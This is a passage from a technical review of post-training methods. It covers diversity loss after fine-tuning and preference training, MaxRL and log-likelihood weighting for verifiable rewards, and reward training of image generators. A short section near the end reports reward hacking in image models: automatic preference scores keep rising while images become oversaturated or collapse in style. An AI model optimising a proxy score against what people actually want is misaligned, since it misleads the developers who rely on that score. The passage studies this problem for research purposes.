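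Other methods change the preference data. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) lists one that selects a varied set of preferred answers and another that records ties, so that one of two similar answers doesn't have to be marked as worse.

### Early measurements

The same paper cites two 2024 studies in which RLHF and DPO reduced diversity relative to the base model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) notes that one of them, by Kirk and colleagues, found a clear reduction in diversity for summarisation but no meaningful difference for instruction following.

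Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post from an AI safety company, questioned the link between rewards and the loss of diversity. It compared three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 series: a base model, one fine-tuned on highly rated samples and one trained with RLHF. On several prompts that asked for a random integer, no model's next-token distribution consistently had the highest entropy. On two of the prompts, the model fine-tuned on highly rated samples concentrated its probability on a few numbers, while the RLHF model did not.

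The first version of the post wrongly used the older davinci as the base model. Commenters pointed out that the other two models came from code-davinci-002, and Conjecture added it to the comparison. The most striking result, that the supposed base model had by far the lowest entropy on one prompt, then disappeared, but the post still found no consistent difference overall. An addendum acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 histograms, published later, were an example of reward training reducing entropy.

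A commenter's more basic objection was that next-token entropy can stay high while whole texts converge. For example, a model could vary its wording and still end every story with a wedding party. Consistent with this concern, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect token-level diversity and the diversity of whole outputs differently.

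### Where Olmo 3 loses its diversity

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured the diversity of whole answers at each stage of training. It used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers published the training data and checkpoints from every stage. The models answered prompts from 15 tasks, with 16 samples per prompt at temperature 0.6. The main measure was again embedding diversity.

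Three kinds of model start from the same base model. The Think models get supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct models start from the fine-tuned Think model and get further fine-tuning on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. Both then go through DPO and reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models get reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without fine-tuning or DPO first.

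| Route | Change in fine-tuning | Change in DPO | Change in reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

(Changes are in percentage points of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks.)

The largest loss of diversity occurs in supervised fine-tuning. This step minimises a forward KL, which favours covering the modes of the training data, even when that data is narrow. Karouzos and colleagues describe the step as maximum likelihood on a low-entropy distribution, because two related teachers write similar answers and the model learns to do the same. The Instruct route supports this explanation, since further likelihood training on more varied data raised diversity from 38% to 62% of its original level. Karouzos and colleagues point out that some of this recovery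 may come simply from retraining a narrowed model.

DPO removed much more diversity from the Instruct models, which still had more left before it. The reinforcement-learning stage used no KL penalty, so a reverse-KL penalty cannot explain its effects. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the Instruct model lost diversity equal to 37% of the base model's during this stage, although the average loss over all tasks was small.

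The RL-Zero models may have kept their diversity because training changed them little, so the 93% is weaker evidence that rewards preserve diversity than it appears. These models answered 50–61% of the GSM8K problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. In creative writing, judges preferred them to the base model only about half the time.

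The comparison also cannot fully isolate the effect of the data, because the Think and Instruct routes differ in starting point and answer format as well as in data sources. Karouzos and colleagues tested the effect of format by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell by up to 32 points, but diversity rose only slightly, and on only two tasks. The loss of diversity therefore seems to come from the trained parameters rather than from reasoning before answering.

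### Lost variety and removed errors

A base model's answers may vary partly because many of them are wrong, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct answers, on six tasks with checkable results. The share of the drop in diversity that remained varied widely by task: 83% on instructions with strict format requirements, 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another. The rest of the drop came from losing wrong answers, which is harmless.

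In creative writing, which has no such check, embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20 in the final Think model, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The model used a wider range of phrases to tell more similar stories. A language model acting as judge still preferred its stories to the base model's over 97% of the time, so the final model is better for a user who reads one story, though perhaps not for someone who wants ten different ones.

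### Fine-tuning towards more diversity

If likelihood training copies the diversity of its data, it should also be able to restore diversity. Skobelev and colleagues tested this using the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. This probability is 0.499 for the clerk's coin records, 0.36 for model A, which spreads its probability too widely, and 0.996 for model B, which nearly always writes "heads". Dividing each model's value by the data's gives its collision ratio, which is 0.72 for A and 2.0 for B. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as diverse as the data.

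The forward KL limits this error. Collision probability is an average over pairs of answers, and the KL between the distributions of pairs is twice the KL between those of single answers. Pinsker's inequality then gives

```
| collision(model) − collision(data) |   ≤   √KL(data || model)
```

For model A, the bound is 0.47 and the actual gap is 0.14. As fine-tuning brings the forward KL towards zero, the gap must also approach zero, whether it started positive or negative.

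Fine-tuning on too little data can produce too much or too little diversity. Suppose two answers are equally common, but random differences in the training sample lead half of all runs to assign them probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the other half 30% and 70%. Each answer's probability averages 50% across runs, but each run has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50. A systematic bias towards uniform probabilities can outweigh this loss of diversity. In experiments with 20,000 small transformers on artificial languages, Skobelev and colleagues observed both too much and too little diversity.

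They then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers from three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. Beyond about 3,000 training examples, all four models had ratios within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on fewer examples sometimes moved the ratio further from 1. One model's ratio rose to 2.22 on an American survey before falling back toward 1.

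Exact repeats are rare on programming problems, so Skobelev and colleagues compared the structure of the programs. The initial ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with two models too varied and two too uniform relative to human programmers. All four ratios then moved closer to 1. Post-training had therefore not destroyed these models' ability to give varied answers, at least on tasks for which developers can collect a few thousand human examples. However, a model can have the right amount of variety and still give the wrong answers. For example, a model that swapped the shares of "yes" and "no" in a survey would have a collision ratio of exactly 1.

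## Rewards for correct answers: expected success or its logarithm

For many tasks, a program can judge answers without a model of human preferences. It can compare the final number in a solution with the known answer, run generated code against tests, or check a formal proof. Developers give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

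Let p be the probability that one attempt at a problem succeeds. Standard training raises the average of p over all problems, while maximum likelihood would raise the average of log p.

### What likelihood means here

A language model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, and many different texts can end in the same answer. The success probability adds them all up:

```
p   =   Σ  q( reasoning | problem )      over all reasoning that ends in the correct answer
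```

If a model reaches the correct answer by algebra 3% of the time, by trial and error 1.5% and by a lucky guess 0.5%, its probability p of answering correctly is 0.05. The data distribution puts probability 1 on the correct answer, so its entropy is zero and the forward KL from data to model is −log p. This objective doesn't require the reasoning to resemble human text, whereas supervised fine-tuning on a written solution raises the probability of that particular text.

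*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that right-or-wrong rewards do not depend on how a model divides its probability among correct responses. The same is true of log p, which depends only on p. Maximizing log p therefore pushes a model to give correct responses some probability on every problem, since a single problem with p = 0 makes the loss infinite, but it does not push the model to spread that probability over different solutions to the same problem.

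### The weight 1/p

By the chain rule, the gradient of log p is the gradient of p multiplied by 1/p. Maximizing log p therefore gives a weight of 100 to a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, and a weight of 2 to one that it solves half the time. Standard training, which maximizes p, gives both a weight of 1.

The gradient of p is small for hard problems. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per problem and a logistic function turns the score into p. The slope of p with respect to the score is p(1 − p), which is 0.0099 for the hard problem and 0.25 for the easier one, so standard training changes the easier problem's score about 25 times as fast. The slope of log p is 1 − p, or 0.99 and 0.5, so training on log p changes the hard problem's score about twice as fast. Raising p from 0.1% to 50% in small steps takes about 130 times as long with standard training as with training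 on log p.

A model that can solve every problem every time maximises both objectives. If it can't, the two objectives have different optima. Suppose method A solves 80% of the problems, method B solves the other 20%, and the model can't determine which method a problem needs.

| Share of attempts using A | pass@1 | pass@10 | Average of log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | −0.693 |
| 80% (best for log p) | 68% | 97.9% | −0.500 |
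| 100% (best for p) | 80% | 80% | −∞ |

Maximising average success eliminates method B. Maximising the average logarithm of success uses each method in proportion to the number of problems it solves, much as a language model reproduces the proportions of its training text, but pass@1 is 12 percentage points lower than when maximising average success.

### The logarithm as a sum of pass@k terms

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the two objectives through the chance of repeated failure. The probability that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, and the logarithm has the expansion

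```
log p   =   − (1−p)  −  (1−p)²/2  −  (1−p)³/3  −  …
```

At p = 0.5, the first term is −0.5 and the full sum is −0.693. At p = 0.01, the first term is −0.99 but the full sum is −4.605, so the later terms matter far more for hard problems. Since pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, taking gradients gives

```
∇ log p   =   ∇ pass@1  +  ½ ∇ pass@2  +  ⅓ ∇ pass@3  +  …
```

Standard training keeps only the first term, so the paper describes it as a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood. Keeping the first T terms gives each problem the weight [1 − (1 − p)^T]/p. The table compares these weights with those of GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. With an unlimited number of samples, GRPO's weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)).

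| Success rate p | Standard | First 16 terms | First 128 terms | log p | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 15.9 | 120 | 1,000 | 31.6 |
| 1% | 1 | 14.9 | 72.4 | 100 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 10.1 |

The weight GRPO gives a problem rises again when the model almost always solves it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that this contributes to falling pass@k when the training set contains many easy problems.

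### Dividing by the number of successes

For each problem, a program draws N answers, of which K are correct. The basic reinforcement-learning method, REINFORCE, adds up the log-probability gradients of the correct answers and divides by N. The paper's method, MaxRL, divides the same sum by K instead, and does not estimate each pass@k separately.

If at least one answer is correct, the MaxRL update is an average over random correct answers, and its expected value is exactly the gradient of log p. If none is correct, the update is zero. The probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so on average

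```
expected update   =   [ 1 − (1−p)^N ] · ∇ log p   =   ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + … + (1/N) ∇ pass@N
```

The number of samples therefore determines the objective in MaxRL, whereas in REINFORCE more samples only reduce the noise. With one sample, MaxRL matches standard training, and with more samples it comes closer to maximum likelihood. The practical version of MaxRL also subtracts the average gradient over all N answers to reduce noise. It skips problems without a success, and this removes the last term of the sum.

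The same distinction applies to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains by likelihood on a model's own correct answers. If training uses every correct answer, each problem is weighted by its success rate p, so the first step follows the gradient of average p. If it uses the same number of correct answers for every problem, the first step follows the gradient of average log p.

MaxRL multiplies the gradient of each wrong answer by −1 and that of each correct answer by (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of correct answers in the group (*Don't Let Gains FADE*, 2026). The table gives the multipliers for a group of 16 answers, with the group average subtracted in all three methods.

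| Correct answers out of 16 | REINFORCE: right / wrong | GRPO: right / wrong | MaxRL: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 / −0.06 | 3.87 / −0.26 | 15 / −1 |
| 8 | 0.50 / −0.50 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 |
| 15 | 0.06 / −0.94 | 0.26 / −3.87 | 0.07 / −1 |

A single success in a group of 16 answers counts almost four times as much in MaxRL as in GRPO. GRPO would need far larger groups to reach its theoretical weight of 31.6 for a problem with p = 0.1%. With any of the three methods, the model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 answers are wrong, which happens 85% of the time at p = 1%.

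### Experiments with MaxRL

The first test of MaxRL used a task where exact maximum likelihood is possible: training an image classifier, ResNet-50, from scratch on ImageNet, with a reward of 1 for naming the correct class. The untrained network is right about 0.1% of the time. REINFORCE's accuracy never rose above 0.3% in the first 1,500 steps. With at least 1,024 samples per image, MaxRL performed about as well as ordinary cross-entropy training. GRPO improved with more samples but remained worse.

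They then trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to solve mazes, using a million different mazes so that none had to repeat. MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128. To test a setting where problems do repeat, they trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct for 50 passes over the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The results below use 128 samples per problem, and the maze figures come from a longer run with smaller batches. PKPO is an earlier method that maximises pass@k directly, here with k = 16.

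| Method | Mazes: pass@1 | Mazes: pass@256 | GSM8K: pass@1 | GSM8K: pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.2% | 54.0% | 31.1% | 51.6% |
| PKPO | 74.5% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% | 33.2% | 83.4% |

On GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes over the dataset, and MaxRL overtook them at about 30. By the end, GRPO and RLOO solved most training problems either every time or never, while MaxRL's success rates still varied widely across problems. Repeating a small dataset this many times makes pass@k decline more, so the gap at k = 1,024 is probably larger than in typical training.

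The largest experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 samples per problem. The developers tested both models on AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva. GRPO's pass@k fell clearly behind at large k. MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight comparisons, and its pass@1 was similar to GRPO's or better.

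### The 20-fold gain in efficiency

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* claims in its abstract that its method improves test-time efficiency by up to 20 times over GRPO. This figure is the number of samples the GRPO-trained model needs to reach a given pass@k, divided by the number the paper's model needs. The ratio ranged from 2.3 to 19.2 on the four main benchmarks and reached 20.5 on four additional ones, so 20 is near the maximum rather than typical.

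Such a ratio can be large even when the difference in accuracy is modest. If pass@k rises by two points with each doubling of k, a model that leads by less than nine points can match the other's pass rate with one-twentieth of the samples. MaxRL's answers were also generally longer, so a ratio of samples overstates the reduction in computation.

The claim also assumes a perfect checker that picks out the right answer. Formal proofs have one, and good tests for a program are close to one, but a user with an unsolved mathematics problem usually has none. A common substitute is majority voting, which takes the most frequent final answer. With 2,048 or 4,096 votes per problem, the 4-billion-parameter models scored as follows.

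| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| BeyondAIME | 7.0% | 7.0% | 14.0% |
| MATH-500 | 69.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Minerva | 18.8% | 27.2% | 28.7% |

MaxRL still leads on every benchmark, but its lead on each AIME test is one problem out of 30. When there is no checker and the answer is chosen by vote, most of the correct answers that pass@k counts are too rare to win.

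### Maximising pass@k directly

If users will draw k samples and keep the best, developers could maximise pass@k. The weight on each problem is then k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 16, this is 13.8 at p = 1% but only 0.0005 at p = 50%, so training almost stops improving the model's success rate on a problem once it reaches 50%. The logarithm combines pass@k for all values of k, and its weight at p = 50% is 2.

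The large weights also make the updates noisy. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) calculates that the variance can grow with the square of k on hard problems. Its remedy, a normalised weight, removes this growth but makes the expected gradient on the hardest problems too small by a factor of k.

PKPO with k = 16 had a lower pass@16 than MaxRL on mazes (76.7% against 92.2%) and on GSM8K (53.6% against 60.3%), even though PKPO was trained to maximize pass@16. MaxRL's developers suggest that combining many values of k makes better use of the training signal. Part of the gap may also come from how PKPO estimates its gradient. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) show in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that PKPO's multipliers are never negative, so they average above zero and add noise. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, subtracting a suitable baseline cut the gradient variance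 by 77.4% and improved average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks by 2.4%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it improved average pass@256 by 5.2%. This suggests that the comparison with MaxRL understates what a pass@k objective can achieve.

### Whether the logarithm is the best choice

*RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) replaces the weight 1/p with 1/p^γ. Setting γ to 0 gives standard training, and setting it to 1 gives maximum likelihood. Larger values emphasise hard problems even more. At γ = 1.5, a problem with a 1% success rate gets a weight of 1,000.

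With finite samples, each update is the average gradient of the correct answers multiplied by a factor that depends on how many there are. If one answer in 16 is correct, the factor is 1/16 at γ = 0, 1 at γ = 1 and 8.5 at γ = 2. A single lucky answer can therefore cause a large update at γ = 2. Zheng proves that the best γ depends on the evaluation metric, on how easily each problem's success rate changes, and on this sampling noise, so γ = 1 is not best in general. Zheng supports this with proofs and simplified examples, not experiments on trained models.

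A single small, noise-free step improves pass@1 most at γ = 0, because it follows the gradient of average p, which is by definition the direction of steepest increase. MaxRL's higher final pass@1 must therefore come from how training develops over many steps, which fits its slow start on GSM8K. MaxRL's developers also tested an intermediate setting, equivalent to γ = 0.5, which finished about 20 points behind MaxRL at pass@2,048 on GSM8K.

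Other researchers have proposed similar weights. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also uses 1/p, to prevent stagnation on hard problems. *CurveRL* (2026) describes the appeal to maximum likelihood as heuristic and bases its weights on how a problem's success rate ranks among those of the other problems.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to graded rewards between 0 and 1. Its method, TailRL, maximises the log-probability that the reward exceeds a random threshold, averaged over thresholds. Suppose one model always earns 0.5, while another earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both have the same average reward, but the first has a TailRL objective of −∞, because its reward never exceeds a threshold above 0.5, while the second has an objective of −0.693. For right-or-wrong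 rewards, TailRL is identical to MaxRL.

Models trained with TailRL learned to solve mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where methods based on expected reward failed. On a task of locating items on a computer screen, TailRL matched RLOO's pass@1,024 with 128 to 256 times fewer samples. On a task of speeding up programs, the best of the TailRL model's 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times faster, while models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the original program. TailRL's team overlaps with MaxRL's, so these results are not an independent replication.

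### Gains beyond the base model

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a dispute about what this kind of training adds. According to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, it found that trained models can have a lower pass@k than their base models when k is large, even though they are ahead at k = 1. In those cases, the base model solves more problems when given enough samples and a perfect checker. On this view, training makes the model more reliable at what it could already do, but less likely to find rarer solutions.

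The example with two methods shows how the curves can cross. The model that uses only method A solves 80% of the problems however many attempts it makes. The model that uses A and B equally often solves 50% with one attempt, 75% with two and 87.5% with three. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves more generally that when a model shares strategies across problems and those strategies have specialised, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem.

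*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a mechanism based on group size. If a problem's success rate is well below 1/N, where N is the number of samples in a group, most groups contain no correct answer and give no direct reward signal. Updates from easier problems still change the shared parameters and make the model's answers less varied, so a rare solution can disappear before it is rewarded. Giving more weight to sampled successes, as MaxRL does, cannot prevent this on its own.

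*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* cites several papers with the opposite result. In ProRL (2025), training on a mixture of reasoning puzzles improved pass@k on a task left out of training. A 2025 paper by Cheng and colleagues found gains particularly on tasks that were probably rare in pretraining, and a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues found that models can learn new skills by combining old ones.

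A newer controlled comparison, *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), gives mixed support to the sceptics. It trained a base model on the same problems with either GRPO or rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It measured average success on the whole test set and pass@k on the first 100 test problems.

| Training | Average success | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.5% | 80.3% | 98.0% |
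| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 51.2% | 83.0% | 95.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 92.7% | 96.7% |
| Reward for format only | 60.3% | 82.7% | 94.0% |

GRPO's large lead at small k disappears at k = 64, where the difference from the base model is within the margin of error. But the base model already solves 98 of 100 problems, which leaves almost no room for improvement, so this test could hardly have detected new abilities. In a single run, the format reward, which ignores whether answers are correct, produced over half of GRPO's gain in average success.

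For tasks with several rounds of action, by contrast, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as k increased. This held for GRPO and two other algorithms, and for models from the Qwen, InternVL and Llama families. *MAG* (2026) reports a similar gain for agents that operate websites, with pass@6 rising from 14.4% to 21.3%. This evidence is weaker because six attempts are few and the training included expert demonstrations, which can introduce solutions the model would not have found itself.

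A language model already gives every text a nonzero probability, so training can only change which problems it solves in a practical number of attempts. MaxRL's developers gave each model 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. The base model and the GRPO model each solved 23, and the MaxRL model solved 27, including three that neither of the others solved. The developers conclude that MaxRL can create capabilities beyond those of the base model.

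The three extra problems are weak evidence for this. The MaxRL model answered them correctly 15 times in 12,288 attempts, or 0.12% of the time. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. Even if the reasoning behind those 15 answers was sound, a model with no correct answers in 4,096 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 0.07%, at 95% confidence.

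The developers also found that the base model gave these 15 solutions much lower probability per token than its own wrong answers. But a model usually gives higher probability to its own text than to another model's. A fairer comparison would use the MaxRL model's solutions to problems the base model can also solve.

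## Rewards for image and video generators

Reward training of a language model relies on the gradient of each output's log-probability. If q(x) is the probability that the model gives to output x, and R(x) is its reward, then

```
gradient of the average reward   =   average of  [ R(x) − b ] · ∇ log q(x)
```

The average is over the model's own outputs, and b is a baseline, usually the average reward of several outputs for the same prompt. A language model computes log q(x) exactly, but a diffusion or flow-matching model would need far more computation to do so, because many paths lead from noise to the same image. Developers therefore use one of two substitutes for log q(x).

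### Adding up the sampler's steps

Each step of a noisy sampler draws from a Gaussian, so its density has a simple formula, and the log-densities of the steps add up to the log-probability of the whole path. *SHIFT* (2026) describes sampling as a multi-step decision process in which the reward arrives only at the end.

Suppose the network predicts a mean of 0.50 for one value, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.10, and the sampler draws 0.57. The gradient of the log-density with respect to the mean is (0.57 − 0.50)/0.10², or 7. Training moves the mean up towards 0.57 if the finished image scores above the baseline, and down if it scores below.

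The gradient of a path's log-probability, averaged over all the paths to an image, equals the gradient of the image's log-probability. The method is therefore correct on average, even though the log-probability of one path is not that of the image. However, it adds noise to the gradient and requires storing every step. It also requires a noisy sampler, because a step without noise has no density. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a noisy sampler takes about 40 steps to produce a stable image, while a deterministic one takes 10.

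### Using the pretraining loss instead

The other substitute needs only the finished image, so any sampler can generate it. The training program adds fresh noise to the image, measures the pretraining loss and treats the negative of that loss as the log-likelihood, since a suitably weighted loss is the negative ELBO up to a constant. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain that reward training then becomes a weighted form of pretraining on the model's own images. Each image's weight is its reward minus the baseline, so training lowers the loss on images with rewards above the baseline and raises it on those below it.

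This estimate has a bias that the path method avoids, because the ELBO's gradient also reflects changes in its gap to the log-likelihood. Most methods don't use the ELBO's own weighting either. If a flow model mixes image and noise in the proportions 1 − t and t, and predicts the direction from one to the other, Kingma and Gao's formula implies that the squared error must be weighted by (1 − t)/t to give a bound on the likelihood of clean images. Choi and colleagues compared this weight with a constant one and an adaptive one that rescales each error by its own size. Training was stable and effective only with the constant and adaptive weights.

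### Likelihood estimate, sampler or loss

Choi and colleagues varied the likelihood estimate, the sampler and the loss to find out which matters most. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly released image generator, at 512 by 512 pixels. Two of their rewards are rule-based. GenEval checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the requested arrangement, and an OCR reward checks whether it shows the requested text. The others are automatic scores for aesthetics, agreement with the prompt and likely human preference. The models in the table were trained on GenEval, not on ImageReward, which is a learned preference score.

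| Loss | Likelihood estimate | Sampler | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Path | Noisy | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Plain policy gradient | Path | Noisy, with guidance | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Plain policy gradient | Pretraining loss | Noisy | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Plain policy gradient | Pretraining loss | Deterministic | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| Proximal policy gradient | Pretraining loss | Noisy | 0.96 | 1.35 |
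| Proximal policy gradient | Pretraining loss | Deterministic | 0.96 | 1.26 |
| Advantage regression | Pretraining loss | Noisy | 0.94 | 1.16 |
| Advantage regression | Pretraining loss | Deterministic | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | Pretraining loss | Deterministic | 0.94 | 1.03 |

(The proximal version penalises large changes from one update to the next. Advantage regression fits changes in log-likelihood to the rewards.)

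With the pretraining loss and a deterministic sampler, the model reached a GenEval score of 0.95 in about 90 GPU-hours, 4.68 times faster than with Flow-GRPO, an earlier method that uses path probabilities. The original model scores 0.63 with guidance and 0.24 without it, and the abstract gives the lower figure as the starting score.

Most of the gain comes from the deterministic sampler, which the pretraining loss makes usable. This is a narrower claim than Choi and colleagues' conclusion that the likelihood estimate is the dominant factor. With a noisy sampler, the pretraining loss was only 1.24 times faster than Flow-GRPO, and with the plain policy gradient it finished slightly below the path estimate. The choice of loss hardly affected GenEval, but ImageReward ranged from 1.03 to 1.35 across the four losses with the same estimate and sampler. All these scores are automatic, and Choi and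 colleagues leave diversity measures and video to future work.

### A penalty on whole paths

The usual KL penalty for moving away from the reference model runs into the same obstacle, because the KL between two distributions of images requires their likelihoods. Developers can instead penalise the KL between the two models' distributions of paths. It splits into two parts:

```
KL(paths)   =   KL(final images)   +   average of KL(paths, given the final image)
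```

The last term is never negative, so the path KL is an upper bound on the KL between final images. It is also easy to compute when both models add the same amount of noise, because each step's KL is then a scaled squared distance between two means, as in the diffusion loss. *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization* (2025) applies such a penalty to video, using a weighted sum of squared differences between the two networks' predictions.

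The bound can be loose. Suppose the reference model first moves left or right with equal probability, then produces image A or B with equal probability regardless of the first move. If training makes the model move left 90% of the time and changes nothing else, the image distribution stays the same, so the KL between the new and old image distributions is zero. The path KL is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats, so the penalty discourages a change that doesn't affect the images.

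A path penalty can also block a useful change. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* that the ideal solution would also change the distribution of the starting noise, but the sampler always starts from the same Gaussian. In an extreme case, the reference model always turns half of the starting points into good images and the other half into bad ones. A penalty on final images would let training make nearly all images good. Under a path penalty, getting a good image from a bad starting point makes the KL infinite, so half of the images stay bad.

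### Higher scores and narrower images

Each automatic reward measures only part of what people want from an image. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking in image generation as a rise in the score while people judge the images worse. In one example from *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the score from HPSv2, a model of human preferences, kept rising while image quality collapsed around step 160 and colours became severely oversaturated. With another reward model, the images drifted towards an unnatural dark style.

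*Pref-GRPO* partly blames GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores in a group. If half of the images score 0.30 and half 0.31, they get the same multipliers, −1 and +1, as if they had scored 0.1 and 0.9. A meaningless difference can therefore affect training as strongly as a real one. The paper instead rewards images for how often they win pairwise comparisons within the group.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured how reward training affects the variety of generated images. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with HPS-v2.1 as the reward and tested it with 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different faces, artistic styles, layouts or photographic tones.

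| Model | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tone variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align (their method) | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

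Flow-GRPO had the highest reward but lost three-quarters of the original style coverage. Both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO, produced nearly identical faces for prompts about different people and ignored requests for black-and-white pictures. The lower GenEval scores are further evidence that the reward rose without the models improving in general.

Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to biases in the reward model, which favours smooth, glossy images. Adding the word "realistic" to the prompt given to the reward model lowers the score of such an image. D²-Align learns a similar correction as a vector in the reward model's representation of the prompt, then maximises the corrected reward. It still maximises a reward but gives more variety than the original model on all four measures, so reward maximisation alone can't explain the collapse. The comparison is imperfect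 because D²-Align also stopped at a lower HPS-v2.1 score. Besides the automatic scores, Chen and colleagues report that D²-Align had the best win rate in a user study.

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) reports that training on PickScore, a preference model, tends to sacrifice image quality. Its method uses an adversarial reward and had a 72.4% win rate for aesthetics in a human evaluation.

### Reshaping intermediate distributions

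Anil and colleagues avoid estimating likelihoods by using rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They sample images from the original model, keep those with the highest reward, and fine-tune on them with the ordinary denoising loss. The distribution of the kept images is the optimum of a KL-penalised objective with a transformed reward. The KL term in that objective compares distributions over final images rather than over denoising paths.

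This selection also limits how concentrated the distribution can become. Keeping the best 10 of 100 images can't make any image more than ten times as probable as before, so the KL divergence from the original distribution is at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats. By contrast, ordinary reward training with a small KL coefficient can change the odds between two outputs by many orders of magnitude.

P-GRAFT, the paper's main method, uses the new model only for the earlier, noisier denoising steps and lets the original model finish the image. The final reward is hard to predict from a very noisy image, which makes the training signal less reliable, but the denoising function is simpler to learn at high noise. Using the new model for the first three-quarters of the steps balanced these effects best in the paper's tests. On the GenAI-Bench prompts, this raised Stable Diffusion 2's VQAScore, an automatic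 measure of agreement with the prompt, from 66.9 to 71.9. Training the whole process on selected images gave 70.5, and DDPO, a policy-gradient method, gave 65.7.

VQAScore was both the training reward and the evaluation metric, and these results do not measure diversity. The evidence that P-GRAFT stays closer to the original distribution comes from page layouts. The FID of generated layouts against real ones rose from 8.32 to 10.68 when the new model handled every step, but only to 9.91 with P-GRAFT.

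### Matching the probabilities of paths

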